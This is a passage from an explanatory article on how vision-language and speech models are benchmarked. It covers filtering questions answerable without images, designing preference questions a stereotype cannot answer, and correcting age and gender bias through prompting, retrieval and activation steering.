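The shortcut score is therefore 0.24. The researchers keep questions that score 0.1 or less, so they would drop this one. If the video had raised both probabilities by 0.30, V(*q*) would be 0.40 and the score would be −0.10, so they would keep the question even though two of the three text-only models could guess the answer.

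The table shows the effect on two benchmarks for LLaVA-OneVision-8B, a model that played no part in the scoring.

| Benchmark | Questions | Without video | With video |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU, all | 2,453 | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| MM-AU, filtered | 836 | 30.4% | 37.8% |
| VRU-Accident, all | 6,000 | 50.1% | 63.0% |
| VRU-Accident, filtered | 4,088 | 43.8% | 69.3% |

On the full MM-AU set, the video didn't help. Every question asks for the cause of the accident, and the wrong options are the causes of other kinds of accident, so some answers are correct for many questions. After filtering, the video raised accuracy by 7.4 points. A wider gap was likely because the score favours questions on which video helped two other VLMs. But the model tested wasn't one of those two, which suggests that the filter found more than their quirks. Comparing the filter with random removal of questions would have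 made the evidence stronger.

Korkut and colleagues also compared their shortcut score with B-Clean, a filter proposed by Asadi and colleagues that drops any question at least one of the chosen models answers correctly without the image. They conclude that B-Clean removes too many useful questions, because adding the video apparently lowered accuracy by 19.9 points on the MM-AU questions it kept. That drop is impossible, because in the same table accuracy without video is 5.0 points below the chance rate of 20 per cent, or about 15 per cent. Accuracy with video was 23.5 per cent, which implies a gain of about 8.6 points, slightly more than with the shortcut score. Until the researchers correct the figures, the comparison doesn't show which filter is better.

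### Whether extended thinking helps without images

Blind scores can also come from giving the same answer every time a question is asked. Researchers found this in October 2026 with thirteen tasks about computer-generated 3D objects, most of them built from coloured blocks. When they removed the images, three open models said that every object had three visible levels, and they scored 43 per cent because that was the share of objects with three. On a question about the symmetry of an object's outline, the models scored 56 to 58 per cent both with and without the images.

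The order of the options can also let a model answer correctly without the image. In one version of a block-counting task, the researchers listed five numbers from smallest to largest and always put the correct one third. Gemma4-31B scored 78 per cent with the images. Without them, it chose the third option every time and scored 100 per cent.

The researchers then repeated the test with extended thinking, a setting where a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The table shows average accuracy for the three models without images.

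| Task | Without extended thinking | With extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Is any column taller than a given height? | 41.0% | 51.4% |
| How many levels are visible? | 43.0% | 32.0% |
| How many blocks? (third option always correct) | 80.9% | 55.3% |
| How many colours? | 7.3% | 8.7% |
| How many blocks of each colour? | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without the images, thinking changed the models' guesses but couldn't supply the missing information. On the first task, one model without thinking always gave the answer that was right for 77 per cent of the objects, and the other two always gave the opposite answer. With thinking, their answers varied, and their average accuracy rose by 10.4 points to about the level of a coin toss. The same models averaged 83.5 per cent with the images and no thinking.

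A rise in a blind score after thinking therefore doesn't mean a model reasoned its way to the answer. A fall isn't necessarily bad either, since the model may only have stopped repeating the most common answer. Researchers have to supply the image to find out whether thinking helps a model use it. When they did so here, thinking raised the accuracy of twelve open models at counting colours by an average of 13.9 points, but the models still almost never counted the blocks of every colour correctly.

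### How pruning changes the test

Pruning a benchmark changes what it tests. The filters used to create VSI-Bench-Debiased removed 85.7 per cent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3 per cent of the easy ones, so an average score now gives far more weight to the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore offer the set as an addition to VSI-Bench, not a replacement.

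Pruning also makes unusual cases more common than they are in practice. If a filter drops questions about objects of typical size, a model that sensibly combines the image with prior knowledge about dishwashers will do worse on the remaining questions than it would in a real kitchen. A low score on such a set shows that a model relies on its prior, but not how often doing so would cause mistakes in ordinary use.

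Some filters remove many questions by luck. Three models guessing independently among five options would get at least one right answer on 49 per cent of the questions:

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

B-Clean would discard all of these questions. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images with up to five options per question, it removed 77 per cent of the questions. B-Clean keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image, so many of those left may have wording that points to a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5 per cent on the full benchmark with images, but 15.4 per cent on the remaining questions, which is worse than guessing among five options.

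Yuan and colleagues reduced the role of luck by having each of five models answer every question eight times. They dropped a question if the average accuracy without the image was above 50 per cent, or 80 per cent for yes/no questions. This removed 40.7 per cent of the 23,250 questions in the 18 benchmarks. After two more filters removed questions that were too easy or had faults, 15.7 per cent of MMMU remained.

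The two studies got different results on whether pruning changes how models rank. Yuan and colleagues found that the ranking of 27 models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.98), whereas Asadi and colleagues found that the order of three models changed on two of three benchmarks. Both results are plausible. The 27 models range from very small to among the best available, and a modest change in the questions won't reverse differences that large. The three models in the other study were all leading models with similar scores, so a modest change could reorder them.

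### Shortcuts that a filter misses

A filter can only find the shortcuts that its own models use. After Korkut and colleagues filtered MM-AU, the three text-only models used in the filter scored between 12 and 20 per cent, no better than chance. LLaVA-OneVision-8B, which was not used in the filter, still scored 30.4 per cent without the video.

Brown and colleagues also found that the choice of model matters. When they replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, the two lists of the 1,000 most suspect questions shared about 60 per cent of their entries. A random forest, a simpler statistical model that used features such as an object's average size, differed even more. When each method selected 200 questions to remove, the selections hardly overlapped, so a designer who ran only one test would have missed much of what the other found. The random forest was better at finding questions about the sizes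 of familiar objects.

A filtered test set may also put the models used to filter it at a disadvantage. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested 18 language models on text questions filtered with a version of AFLite. Scores fell most for models built on the same base model as the filter, and the ranking changed with the choice of filter. The filter also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed. This is a particular risk for preference and judgement questions, where disagreement may mean that tastes differ or that the question has no good answer.

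Designers can avoid some of these problems by checking questions as they write them. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) requires each question to be clear, have a single answer, depend on what the image shows, be easy for people and be hard to guess from the text. Models write a short answer instead of choosing from a list of options.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also has models write their own answers. Its questions ask about things that a picture or video implies without showing them, such as why someone stops running after a bus. Three rounds of human review reduced 3,466 draft questions to 522. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6 per cent with the pictures and videos and 6.6 per cent without them. On questions about people's intentions and social roles, its score fell from 46.1 to 4.8 per cent. Without the pictures and videos, it answered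 only four of the 522 questions correctly in all three attempts, and most of the questions it got right had two possible answers. Guo and colleagues didn't train a model on the test, so their results can't rule out patterns that a model could learn. But a model that has to write its own answer can't score well by learning which option is usually right.

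## Designing preference questions that a stereotype cannot answer

A question can pass every blind test and still be easy to answer with a stereotype. Suppose a VLM is given a photo of a woman in her sixties, along with her holiday album, and asked whether she would prefer a trek or the beach. Without the pictures, it has no information about her age and can only guess. With them, it can estimate her age from her face and answer "beach" without using the album, which shows her taste in holidays.

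A blind test can miss a reliance on popular taste in the same way. A model needs the picture of a sofa facing a television to suggest watching football, but it can make that suggestion without using anything it knows about the user. Designers therefore also have to check whether the right answer depends on evidence about the user.

### Balancing the questions

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with two options each. Eighty are stereotype-consistent items, such as older users who prefer the beach, and 20 are stereotype-inconsistent. Model A gets 90 per cent of the consistent items right but only 40 per cent of the inconsistent ones. Model B gets 80 per cent of both right. Their totals are the same:

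A: 0.9 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 80

B: 0.8 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 80

With 50 items of each kind, A gets 45 + 20 = 65 right and B still gets 80.

| Model | Consistent items | Inconsistent items | Total, 80/20 set | Total, balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 65% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always follows the stereotype | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |

A model that relies only on stereotypes scores the same as the other two models on the original set, but no better than chance on the balanced set.

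The gap between A's two scores also suggests how often it relies on the stereotype. Suppose it follows the stereotype on a share *w* of all questions, and on the rest uses the evidence and is right with probability *a*. Then:

consistent items: *w* + (1 − *w*) × *a* = 0.9

inconsistent items: (1 − *w*) × *a* = 0.4

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *w* = 0.5, and so *a* = 0.8. On this account, A is as accurate as B when it uses the evidence, but it does so for only half of the questions. The calculation assumes that both kinds of item are equally hard. A designer can make this more likely by writing the items in pairs that differ only in the user's album.

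Balancing also makes the score on inconsistent items, the more informative one, more precise. A score of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points with 20 inconsistent items and about 14 with 50.

A balanced set is fair only if the evidence in each item is strong enough to outweigh the group's average preference. If 80 per cent of a group prefer the beach to a trek, the odds start at 4 to 1 in favour of the beach. If the user's album is three times as likely to come from someone who prefers treks, "beach" is still the more probable answer. A model that weighed the evidence correctly would therefore be marked wrong whenever the user in fact preferred treks. The designer can count "beach" as a failure to use the album only if the album favours treks by more than 4 to 1.

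A set of questions that balances the age stereotype can still favour the more popular answer. In a set of 100 questions, half could break the stereotype while "beach" is still the right answer to 70, so a model that always answered "beach" would score 70 per cent. To prevent this, the designer can write 25 questions for each combination of an older or younger user with "beach" or "trek" as the right answer. A model that always follows the stereotype then scores 50 per cent, as does one that always answers "beach".

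### A grid of conditions

Even a good score on a balanced set doesn't show which information a model used. Designers can find out by removing or replacing one piece of information at a time. The grid below combines controls from several studies, many of them on text-only models. None of those studies ran all five conditions together.

Each question in a test might show a picture of a holiday and ask whether a particular user would enjoy it. The user's profile gives her age and includes a few holiday photos she liked. "Yes" is the right answer to half the questions.

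| Condition | What the designer changes | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No image | Removes the holiday picture | Accuracy above 50% means that the wording or the profile gives answers away |
| No user information | Removes the age and the liked photos | Accuracy above 50% means that popular taste or the picture alone gives answers away |
| Demographics only | Keeps the age but removes the liked photos | Answers that follow the user's age show what the model believes about the age group |
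| Another user's profile | Swaps in the photos that someone else liked | Answers that stay the same when the tastes differ mean that the model ignores the photos |
| Another image | Swaps in a holiday that suits the user differently | Answers that stay the same mean that the model ignores the picture |

In the demographics-only condition, accuracy can mislead because a model that always follows the stereotype is right half the time on a balanced set, the same as one that guesses. The designer should instead count how often the model's answers match the stereotype. If the count stays high after the designer restores the liked photos, the model is relying on the stereotype instead of better evidence.

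Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested how well a model could predict a user's preferences from a profile alone. Their text-only benchmark covers how people want an AI assistant to behave, such as whether it should ask before sending a message. They based four simulated users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, so a model might guess the answers by recognising the characters. With the original names and places, the model predicted 53.2 per cent of the preferences correctly. When the researchers replaced the names and places but kept the personalities, it predicted 46.4 per cent, close to the chance level of 45.2. There were only 112 preferences, so the original names and places added about eight correct predictions.

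Giving a model someone else's profile shows how much of a profile's effect depends on it matching the user. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator compared chatbot answers written with and without the user's profile. It preferred those written without the profile in 62.5 per cent of comparisons when it couldn't see the profile, and in 54.8 per cent when it could, a shift of 7.7 points. With a scrambled profile, the shift was about 3.3 points, so the other 4.4, or 57 per cent, depended on the profile matching the user. That share was 66 per cent for the most expressive users and 34 per cent for silent ones.

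If the replacement photos come with a different age, either the photos or the age could explain a changed answer. Using photos from someone of the same age isolates the effect of taste, while changing the age and keeping the photos isolates the effect of the stereotype. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a graded version of this control for text-only models, with replacements ranging from another user's whole profile (the loosest) to another user's record that closely matches the content of the original (the strictest). If a matched record works as well as the user's own, the model needed an example of the task rather than information about the person.

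A model can also seem to have learned a user's preferences when it has learned only her most common answer. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) predicts how individual evaluators will judge AI answers, based on examples from each evaluator. It correctly predicted 51.0 per cent of helpfulness judgements and 48.0 per cent of harmlessness judgements, clearly above the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing among three options. But always predicting each evaluator's most common answer would have scored 46.8 and 49.9 per cent, and neither difference was statistically clear. Similarly, if a user in the holiday test says "yes" to nine trips out of ten, a model that always answers "yes" would score 90 per cent.

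### Rebuilding the labels in MMPB

*MMPB* includes several precautions against guessing. Models flagged questions that seemed to have quality problems, and at least three people reviewed every question. The benchmark also includes negatively phrased yes/no questions, such as "Is this person not present in this photo?", so that a model couldn't do well by always saying "yes". Lyu and colleagues nevertheless identified two shortcuts, which they tried to reduce in MMPB-Clean.

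When questions ask who is in a picture, and the answer is nearly always the same whichever person the question names, a model can learn one answer for each picture and ignore the name. Lyu and colleagues grouped the questions by picture and built the test mainly from groups in which changing the name can change the answer. They kept most of the other groups for training.

The other shortcut affects yes/no questions about preferences, where the form of the question, such as a negation, could point to the answer. The researchers rebuilt these labels with a fixed rule:

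1. Take a picture that *MMPB* links to the tastes of certain users.
2. Find the preferences that all of those users share in the relevant domain, such as travel, and treat them as the meaning of the picture.
3. Check whether the user in the question has any of these preferences. If so, the picture matches the user's taste, and if not, it doesn't.
4. Turn this into "yes" or "no" according to whether the question is positive or negative.

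Suppose the users linked to a picture of a ridge all list mountain treks. The picture matches any user who lists treks, but not one who lists only cruises and museums. Because the correct answer depends on the user, a model cannot answer every question about the picture correctly from the image or popular taste alone.

The researchers left the four-option questions unchanged but added new pairs of users and pictures, raising the number of preference questions from 5,001 to 7,500. All the new pairs are mismatches, so "doesn't match" became a better guess. Anyone copying the method should check the balance of answers afterwards.

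To check the labels, the researchers collected 2,000 human judgements on 200 of the rebuilt questions, and 99.4 per cent agreed with the rule. This is good evidence that the labels follow from the profiles, but not that they reflect real tastes, because *MMPB*'s designers assigned the likes and dislikes instead of asking people about theirs.

The training and test sets of MMPB-Clean share 387 pictures, partly because a group photo can appear in training with a question about one person and in the test with a question about another. This overlap matters for models trained on MMPB-Clean. The study doesn't compare the same models on the old and new labels, so it can't show how much the two shortcuts had raised scores on *MMPB*.

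### When the first option is nearly always right

Shortcuts can also come from the way benchmark designers store and present the options. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found such shortcuts in TasteBench, a benchmark from the company Chance AI. TasteBench has 250 pairs of items, such as posters, logos, book covers and software designs. Three experts chose the better item in each pair based on craft, coherence and fit for purpose, and a model has to make the same choice.

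The experts chose the first item in 239 of the 250 pairs. Without looking at the items, a model could score 95.6 per cent by always choosing the first one, or 91.2 per cent by relying on a telltale word in the filename.

The researchers propose five controls:

- Use only expert judgements as correct answers, and keep clicks and likes out of the test.
- Have at least three experts judge each pair, and drop pairs on which fewer than 60 per cent agree.
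- Randomise which item comes first.
- Remove revealing words from filenames.
- Report each type of item separately, and treat a type on which every model scores 100 per cent as unmeasured.

Randomising the order stopped position from indicating the better item. In a subset of 107 pairs, the better item came first 91.6 per cent of the time before randomisation and 49.5 per cent afterwards. The researchers don't report a similar check for filenames. Randomising the order can't remove the filename cue, because a filename stays with its item.

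The 60 per cent agreement rule had no effect on this set, because when three experts choose between two items, at least two always agree. All three agreed on 247 of the 250 pairs.

Such strong agreement suggests that most pairs were too easy, and none of the controls fixed this. The researchers tested five VLMs on a version with the order randomised, where the better item came first about 47 per cent of the time. All five scored 100 per cent on the brand, book and technology pairs. On the 80 visual pairs, such as posters and photographs, they scored between 83.8 and 91.3 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 95.6 per cent overall, the same as a model that always chose the first item would have scored on the original set.

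Wu and colleagues then looked at a harder subset, on which scores for the visual pairs fell to between 67.5 and 82.5 per cent, while scores for the other three types stayed at 100 per cent. They had chosen those visual pairs partly because the same models got them wrong, so a fall was expected. Telling models apart would require new pairs that are harder to judge.

### Options that reveal the speaker

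Speech researchers have dealt with another kind of giveaway, answer options that mention age or gender. Speech language models take recorded speech as well as text, so they can stereotype a user by voice much as a VLM can by face. *Spoken Stereoset* (2024) tests this by having male and female synthetic voices read sentences such as "We were seated at the bar" and asking the model to choose how the speaker continues. In one option the speaker orders whiskey and talks politics, in another the speaker orders Cosmopolitans and talks fashion, and a third is irrelevant. Since the words are the same for every voice, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the voice.

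The designers intended to keep the speaker's age and gender out of the sentences and options. But one of their examples offers a young speaker an option about "darn dentures". A model may avoid this option just because it recognises that the speaker is young.

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* describes checking every item by hand. In one of the removed items, a speaker preparing for a company gala either puts on a dress and high heels or irons a suit. To choose the dress for a woman's voice, a model may only need to recognise her gender and match it to the clothes. Counting that choice as a stereotype would confuse recognising the speaker's gender with making an unfounded assumption about her. The paper suggests that such words may act as a shortcut but doesn't measure how often models use it. A VLM test with the user's photo would have the same problem if the options mentioned a beard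 or a handbag.

They removed items for other reasons too:

- Some mixed two stereotypes, such as an 80-year-old woman who either sorts old love letters with her grandchildren or teaches them poker.
- Some included an option about theft or violence, which safety training may lead a model to avoid for any speaker.
- Some had a child talking about a playground, where a child-like answer is reasonable personalization.

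This left 67 of 106 items about age and 242 of 489 about gender. For age, the researchers also kept only the voices of adult and elderly men, so that gender couldn't affect the comparison.

### Results on the cleaned set

The original study found little bias. Its four models chose the stereotypical option over the other relevant option 44 to 53 per cent of the time, where 50 means no preference. Eight newer models seem further from 50 on the cleaned set. Qwen3-Omni, for example, chose the stereotypical option for 61.3 per cent of women's voices and 37.1 per cent of men's.

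The results may have changed for reasons other than cleaning. No model was tested on both versions, and the original study combined male and female voices in one score. Averaging Qwen3-Omni's two figures gives 49.2 per cent, which would also have looked unbiased.

Qwen3-Omni chose the option stereotypical for a woman 61.1 per cent of the time even when it heard a man, for whom that option is anti-stereotypical. The model preferred this option whoever was speaking, so its high figure for women isn't evidence of stereotyping by voice either. Across the eight models, the average difference between women's and men's voices was only about 2 points, but it rose to about 9 points when the prompt also stated the speaker's gender.

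The contrast is larger for age. The table shows, for elderly and younger voices, the share of answers that fit the stereotype of an elderly speaker.

| Model | Recognised elderly voices | Voice only: elderly / younger | Age also stated: elderly / younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.0% | 44.3% / 44.2% | 54.2% / 44.6% |
| MOSS-Audio | 96.3% | 60.4% / 60.0% | 78.7% / 50.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88.1% | 53.1% / 53.0% | 85.3% / 32.9% |
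| Voxtral | 13.4% | 48.8% / 49.0% | 75.7% / 37.6% |

None of the four models treated elderly and younger speakers differently when the voice was the only cue to age. Voxtral and Audio Flamingo 3 rarely or never recognised an elderly voice, so they had little chance to stereotype one. MOSS-Audio and Qwen3-Omni usually recognised elderly voices when asked about age, but this didn't affect their choices. When the prompt included the speaker's age, Qwen3-Omni's answers for the two groups differed by 52 points, even without an instruction to consider age.

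A designer who used only voices would have concluded that these models don't stereotype by age. Testing a VLM only with photos of the user would be a similar mistake. Stating the attribute in text as well shows whether the model has the stereotype, and asking it to identify the attribute from the photo shows whether it could have applied the stereotype there.

Words that reveal gender can be useful when the designer wants to test whether a model recognises gender. The same researchers told models to adapt to the speaker's voice and then choose between, for example, a men's and a women's version of the same watch. With male voices, the models chose the men's version 51.1 per cent of the time on average, about the rate expected from guessing. When the prompt stated the gender, most models chose correctly nearly every time.

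### Whose answer is correct?

All of these designs need a correct answer, but questions of taste can have more than one. Suppose a user is choosing among three prints for her living room. She likes the first best, most people prefer the second, and a panel of designers considers the third the best made. Each print is the right answer to a different question, so each benchmark question has to specify whose preference counts as correct.

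A person's own report is the natural standard for a recommendation to that person. But people don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose someone choosing between two prints repeats her earlier choice 80 per cent of the time. If each choice independently matches her settled preference with probability *p*, then:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.80

This gives *p* ≈ 0.89, so even a model that always predicted her settled preference correctly would match a single report only 89 per cent of the time. A designer can estimate this ceiling by asking some questions twice. Without that estimate, a score of 80 per cent is hard to interpret.

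Preferences also vary with circumstances. Of the 56 preferences that Li and colleagues assigned to their four users, 18 differed between work and home, and each user changed five settings over four simulated months. A correct prediction can therefore be marked wrong if the user's profile is out of date. Users may also like several of the options. Lyu and colleagues wrote 40 questions with two acceptable answers each and gave credit for either. The three systems they compared ranked in the same order as on the main test, but 40 questions are too few to show how often models are misjudged when only one answer counts as correct.

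A majority vote measures what most people in a sample prefer. It suits questions about a group, such as how a museum's older visitors would react to a poster. But using it to score answers about individuals rewards the stereotyping the designer wants to detect. If 60 of 100 people prefer one print, a model that recommends it to everyone gets a perfect score, although it is wrong for 40 of them.

The result of a vote also depends on who takes part. In *UXBench Pro*, users who responded little or not at all made up 65.6 per cent of the population. Overall, answers written with the user's profile won 45.2 per cent of comparisons. Giving each group of users equal weight raised the figure to 49.9 per cent, so an apparent preference for answers written without a profile became a tie.

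A benchmark scored against an expert panel measures skill in judging quality by the panel's criteria. That standard suits the question of which of two posters is better designed, but a user may reasonably prefer the worse one. The results also depend on who is on the panel. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that dropping pairs on which experts disagree may discard contested cases of taste. The 60 per cent rule would start to remove such pairs if their panel were larger. Contested pairs are among the most useful questions for a benchmark about individual preferences, because knowing what people generally like helps least in answering them.

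## Correcting a model without retraining it

Retraining a VLM is expensive, and most developers who build on one can't change its parameters. If a model gives photos lower ratings whenever it answers for an older viewer, they can reword the instructions or add better evidence to the prompt. With an open model, they can also adjust its activations while it generates an answer.

### Instructions and self-criticism

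The easiest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt. *MMPB*'s reminder about the user's stated preferences made no significant difference, but that reminder pointed to facts the model already had. A warning against stereotypes is instead meant to remove an assumption.

Ridoy and colleagues tested such a warning after finding that an age persona changed models' ratings on the wrong images. They used GPT-5.6 Luna Pro and 300 of their 900 photos, chosen to match the full set in pleasantness and in the size of people's age differences. One method added an instruction not to rely on age stereotypes. Another used a chain of prompts in which the model described the photo without a persona, rated it as someone of the stated age, criticised its draft, and revised the draft once if the criticism called for it. The critic prompt told the model to look for assumptions about frailty, fear of risk,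 nostalgia, reduced enjoyment or disapproval that didn't come from the photo.

Four further methods gave the model people's ratings of other photos. In the table, "right direction" is the share of photos, among those where the persona changed the model's rating, on which the change had the same sign as the age difference in people's ratings. Fidelity again has a ceiling of about 0.6. The error is the average gap between the age difference in the model's ratings and that in people's, in points on the seven-point scale.

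| Method | Right direction | Fidelity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 39% | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Instruction not to stereotype | 44% | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Critic and reviser | 40% | −0.02 | 0.54 |
| Critic plus human ratings | 71% | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Panel plus human ratings | 88% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Tested rule | 87% | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Tested rule plus panel | 87% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

GPT-5.6 Luna Pro averaged 42 per cent on direction across the two corrections, the instruction and the critic. It scored 39 per cent with a direct prompt, so the corrections made no clear difference. They look harmful in Ridoy and colleagues' comparison because it uses the 51 per cent for direct prompting of all 17 models in their main study. The critic chain corrected the direction on 51 photos and made it wrong on 36.

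### Why the critic failed

The critic flagged about 70 per cent of the drafts, but the revisions mostly raised the older persona's ratings for photos of all kinds. This helped on pleasant photos with sensitive content, such as nudity. With a direct prompt, the older persona rated these photos 0.54 points below the young one. The instruction reduced the gap to 0.37 points, and the critic reduced it to 0.01. Real older people rated the photos 0.24 points higher than young people did, so the critic removed the stereotype but did not reproduce the actual age difference.

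Adding the same amount to every rating can't correct an error that differs from photo to photo. Suppose older people like one photo 0.3 points more than young people do and another 0.3 points less, but the model rates both 0.2 points lower when answering as an older person than as a young one. Adding 0.4 to both older-person ratings turns each difference into +0.2, which is the right direction for the first photo but the wrong one for the second.

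The critic could not tell the two photos apart without data on which one older people prefer. It was the same model as the rater and worked from the same photo, so it could detect a cliché about old age but had no better information to replace it with. Extended thinking without images has the same limit.

### Adding people's ratings of other photos

Giving the critic chain human ratings raised its score on direction from 40 to 71 per cent. The best method, which the paper calls S4, replaced the critic with a panel of simulated raters. It has five steps:

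1. The model describes the photo without mentioning age.
2. A search program compares descriptions and retrieves similar photos. For each one, it supplies people's average ratings and the estimated difference between older and young raters.
3. For each age group, the model plays five raters who differ in gender, background and temperament. Each rates the photo with the retrieved ratings in view.
4. A calibration prompt starts from the model's own rating without a persona and sets one rating for each age group. It sizes the differences to fit the human evidence, because the simulated panels tend to exaggerate.
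5. An audit prompt looks for stereotyped descriptions and for age differences outside the range of the evidence. If it finds any, the model repeats the calibration once.

The search skipped photos that shared a list or theme with the target, so the model never received people's ratings of the target or a near copy.

Suppose the model rates a photo of a lake at 5.0 without a persona. On similar photos, older people's ratings are 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than young people's. The simulated panels average 4.6 for young raters and 5.8 for older ones, a gap of 1.2. With the calibration prompt, the model might then give 4.9 for young raters and 5.2 for older ones. If the gap stayed at 1.2, the audit should flag it.

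S4 corrected the direct prompt's direction on 211 photos and made it wrong on 15. The two rule-based methods had the model turn the retrieved ratings into a general statement, for example that older adults rate calm and affectionate animal photos more highly, and test it on other photos. They did about as well as S4 on direction but had only half its fidelity, probably because one sentence can't include all the detail in the ratings.

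### A simple rule does better on direction

Ridoy and colleagues had picked S4 because it did best on the 300 photos, and selecting a method this way tends to overstate how well it works. They therefore ran it unchanged on the remaining 600. It still got the direction right 85.3 per cent of the time, but its fidelity fell from 0.27 to 0.105, or about 18 per cent of the ceiling. This fidelity was 0.130 higher than with direct prompting, but the 95 per cent interval for the gain ran from 0.006 to 0.254, so the true gain could be close to zero.

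They also tried a rule that uses no model. It predicts the age difference from how pleasant people find a photo on average, using a relationship fitted to other photos. The rule predicted the direction correctly 94.3 per cent of the time. Its average error was 0.133 points, compared with 0.210 for S4 and 0.511 for direct prompting. S4 may have gained most of its accuracy by picking up the same link between pleasantness and age from the retrieved ratings.

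The comparison favours the rule in two ways. The rule uses people's average rating of the same photo, which S4 never receives. The estimates of the human age differences are also partly based on pleasantness, so a rule based on pleasantness should match them well. A museum would have no ratings of a new poster to put into the rule. It could instead use the model's rating without a persona, which correlates with people's at 0.89 for GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, but the rule would be somewhat less accurate.

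The rule can't distinguish between two equally pleasant photos, so S4's fidelity of 0.105 is a gain over it, though a small one for a method with so many steps. Retrieval also depends on the quality of the ratings, and few of the raters were older people.

### Examples placed in the prompt

Developers often give a model a few worked examples to follow before asking it a question, a technique called in-context learning. The choice of examples can itself introduce bias. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, gave six open VLMs up to eight examples that showed only men, only women, equal numbers of both, or a random selection. They compared the models' error rates on new photos of men and women.

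The effect was largest when a model had to choose a pronoun. The researchers gave it a photo of someone at work and the start of a sentence, such as "The doctor and", then checked whether "his" or "her" was the more probable next word. Without examples, MiniCPM's error rate was 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. After eight examples showing women, it was 27.2 points higher for men. On a harder version with two people in the photo, Qwen-VL got the pronoun wrong for 85.5 per cent of women after examples showing men, but for 9.7 per cent after examples showing women.

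The shift in image captions was in the same direction but much smaller. Phi-3.5-Vision made errors on 2.25 per cent of the women after examples showing men and on 0.79 per cent after examples showing women. Captions that avoided gender counted as correct, which kept the error rates low. When three of the models answered general questions about photos, the gender of the people in the examples made almost no difference. Xiang and colleagues conclude that such examples matter only when the answer contains gendered words.

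Balancing the examples can narrow the gap between men's and women's error rates without restoring it to its original size. In Phi-3.5-Vision's captions, the gap was 0.09 points with no examples, 1.88 with eight examples showing only men, 2.14 with eight showing only women, and 0.75 with eight balanced examples. The gaps with no examples and with balanced examples are both small.

Choosing the examples most similar to the new photo didn't help either. The pool contained 538 photos of men and 267 of women, so the search mostly returned men. Phi-3.5-Vision then favoured men at least as much as it did when all the examples showed men. Balancing the pool removed only part of the gap. A standard measure of how well captions match their images hardly changed in any of these tests, so a developer monitoring only caption quality would have missed the shift.

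Xiang and colleagues also replaced the photos in the examples with images generated by computer from the same captions. This reduced the gender gap for three of four models, even when the researchers counted only captions that mentioned a gender. Phi-3.5-Vision had the largest reductions. After eight examples showing women, its gap fell from 2.53 points to 1.63 with images from one generator and to 1.94 with images from another. All the other changes were below half a point, or about five of the 1,065 test photos of each gender.

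The study was about words for men and women, not tastes. A developer's examples of older users choosing the beach might similarly bias the model towards "beach", but that would need its own test.

### How activation steering works

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for a particular prompt, and leaves its parameters alone. A developer collects the activations for two sets of inputs that differ in the trait to be removed, such as faces the model recognises and faces it doesn't. Averaging each set and subtracting one average from the other gives a direction. While the model processes a new input, the developer adds a multiple of that direction to its activations:

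new activations = old activations + α × (average for unknown faces − average for known faces)

Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (4, 1) for known faces and (2, 2) for unknown ones. Subtracting the first average from the second gives (−2, +1). With α = 1, a new photo's activations of (5, 3) would become (3, 4), and the model would continue with those values. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer. A larger α changes the activations more, and if it is too large, they no longer resemble anything the model can use.

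### Recognising a face instead of judging its age

*When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to what it calls the identity shortcut. Gemma 3 estimated the actor Will Smith's age as 50 from a photo taken when he was 32. He was close to 50 when the model's training data ended, so it had apparently recognised him and recalled his age instead of estimating it from the face. Adding heavy noise to the photo didn't change the estimate, but it did for a photo of a stranger. A benchmark full of celebrities can therefore make a model look much more robust than it is.

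To measure the effect, the researchers compared VLMs with MiVOLO, a specialised age estimator that had probably not learned to recognise celebrities. Gemma 3's estimates differed from MiVOLO's by an average of 5.55 years for celebrities Gemma 3 recognised and 4.39 years for a random sample, so recognition added about 1.2 years to the difference. It added about 1.5 years for Gemini 3 Flash and less than half a year for the other four models. Some models also seemed to mistake strangers for celebrities. For photos from videos published after the models' training, 17.7 per cent of Qwen 3.5's activations and 10.9 per cent of Gemma 4's resembled those for familiar faces.

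Telling the models to ignore the person's identity or to focus on appearance made no difference. The researchers therefore steered the first half of each model's layers towards the average for unknown faces, with α = 3. The table gives the average error in years on AgeDB, which contains celebrities, and FG-Net, which doesn't.

| Model | AgeDB, before | AgeDB, after | FG-Net, before | FG-Net, after |
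|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 9.21 | 8.93 | 7.06 | 7.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8.94 | 7.78 | 9.03 | 7.02 |
| Gemma 3 | 8.48 | 8.01 | 8.36 | 6.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 13.52 | 10.72 | 8.80 | 7.17 |
| Gemma 4 | 6.50 | 6.73 | 5.23 | 5.08 |

The error fell by 10.8 per cent on average and by 25 per cent in the best case, Gemma 3 on FG-Net. It rose slightly in two of the ten cases. Gemma 4, the most accurate model to begin with, barely improved.

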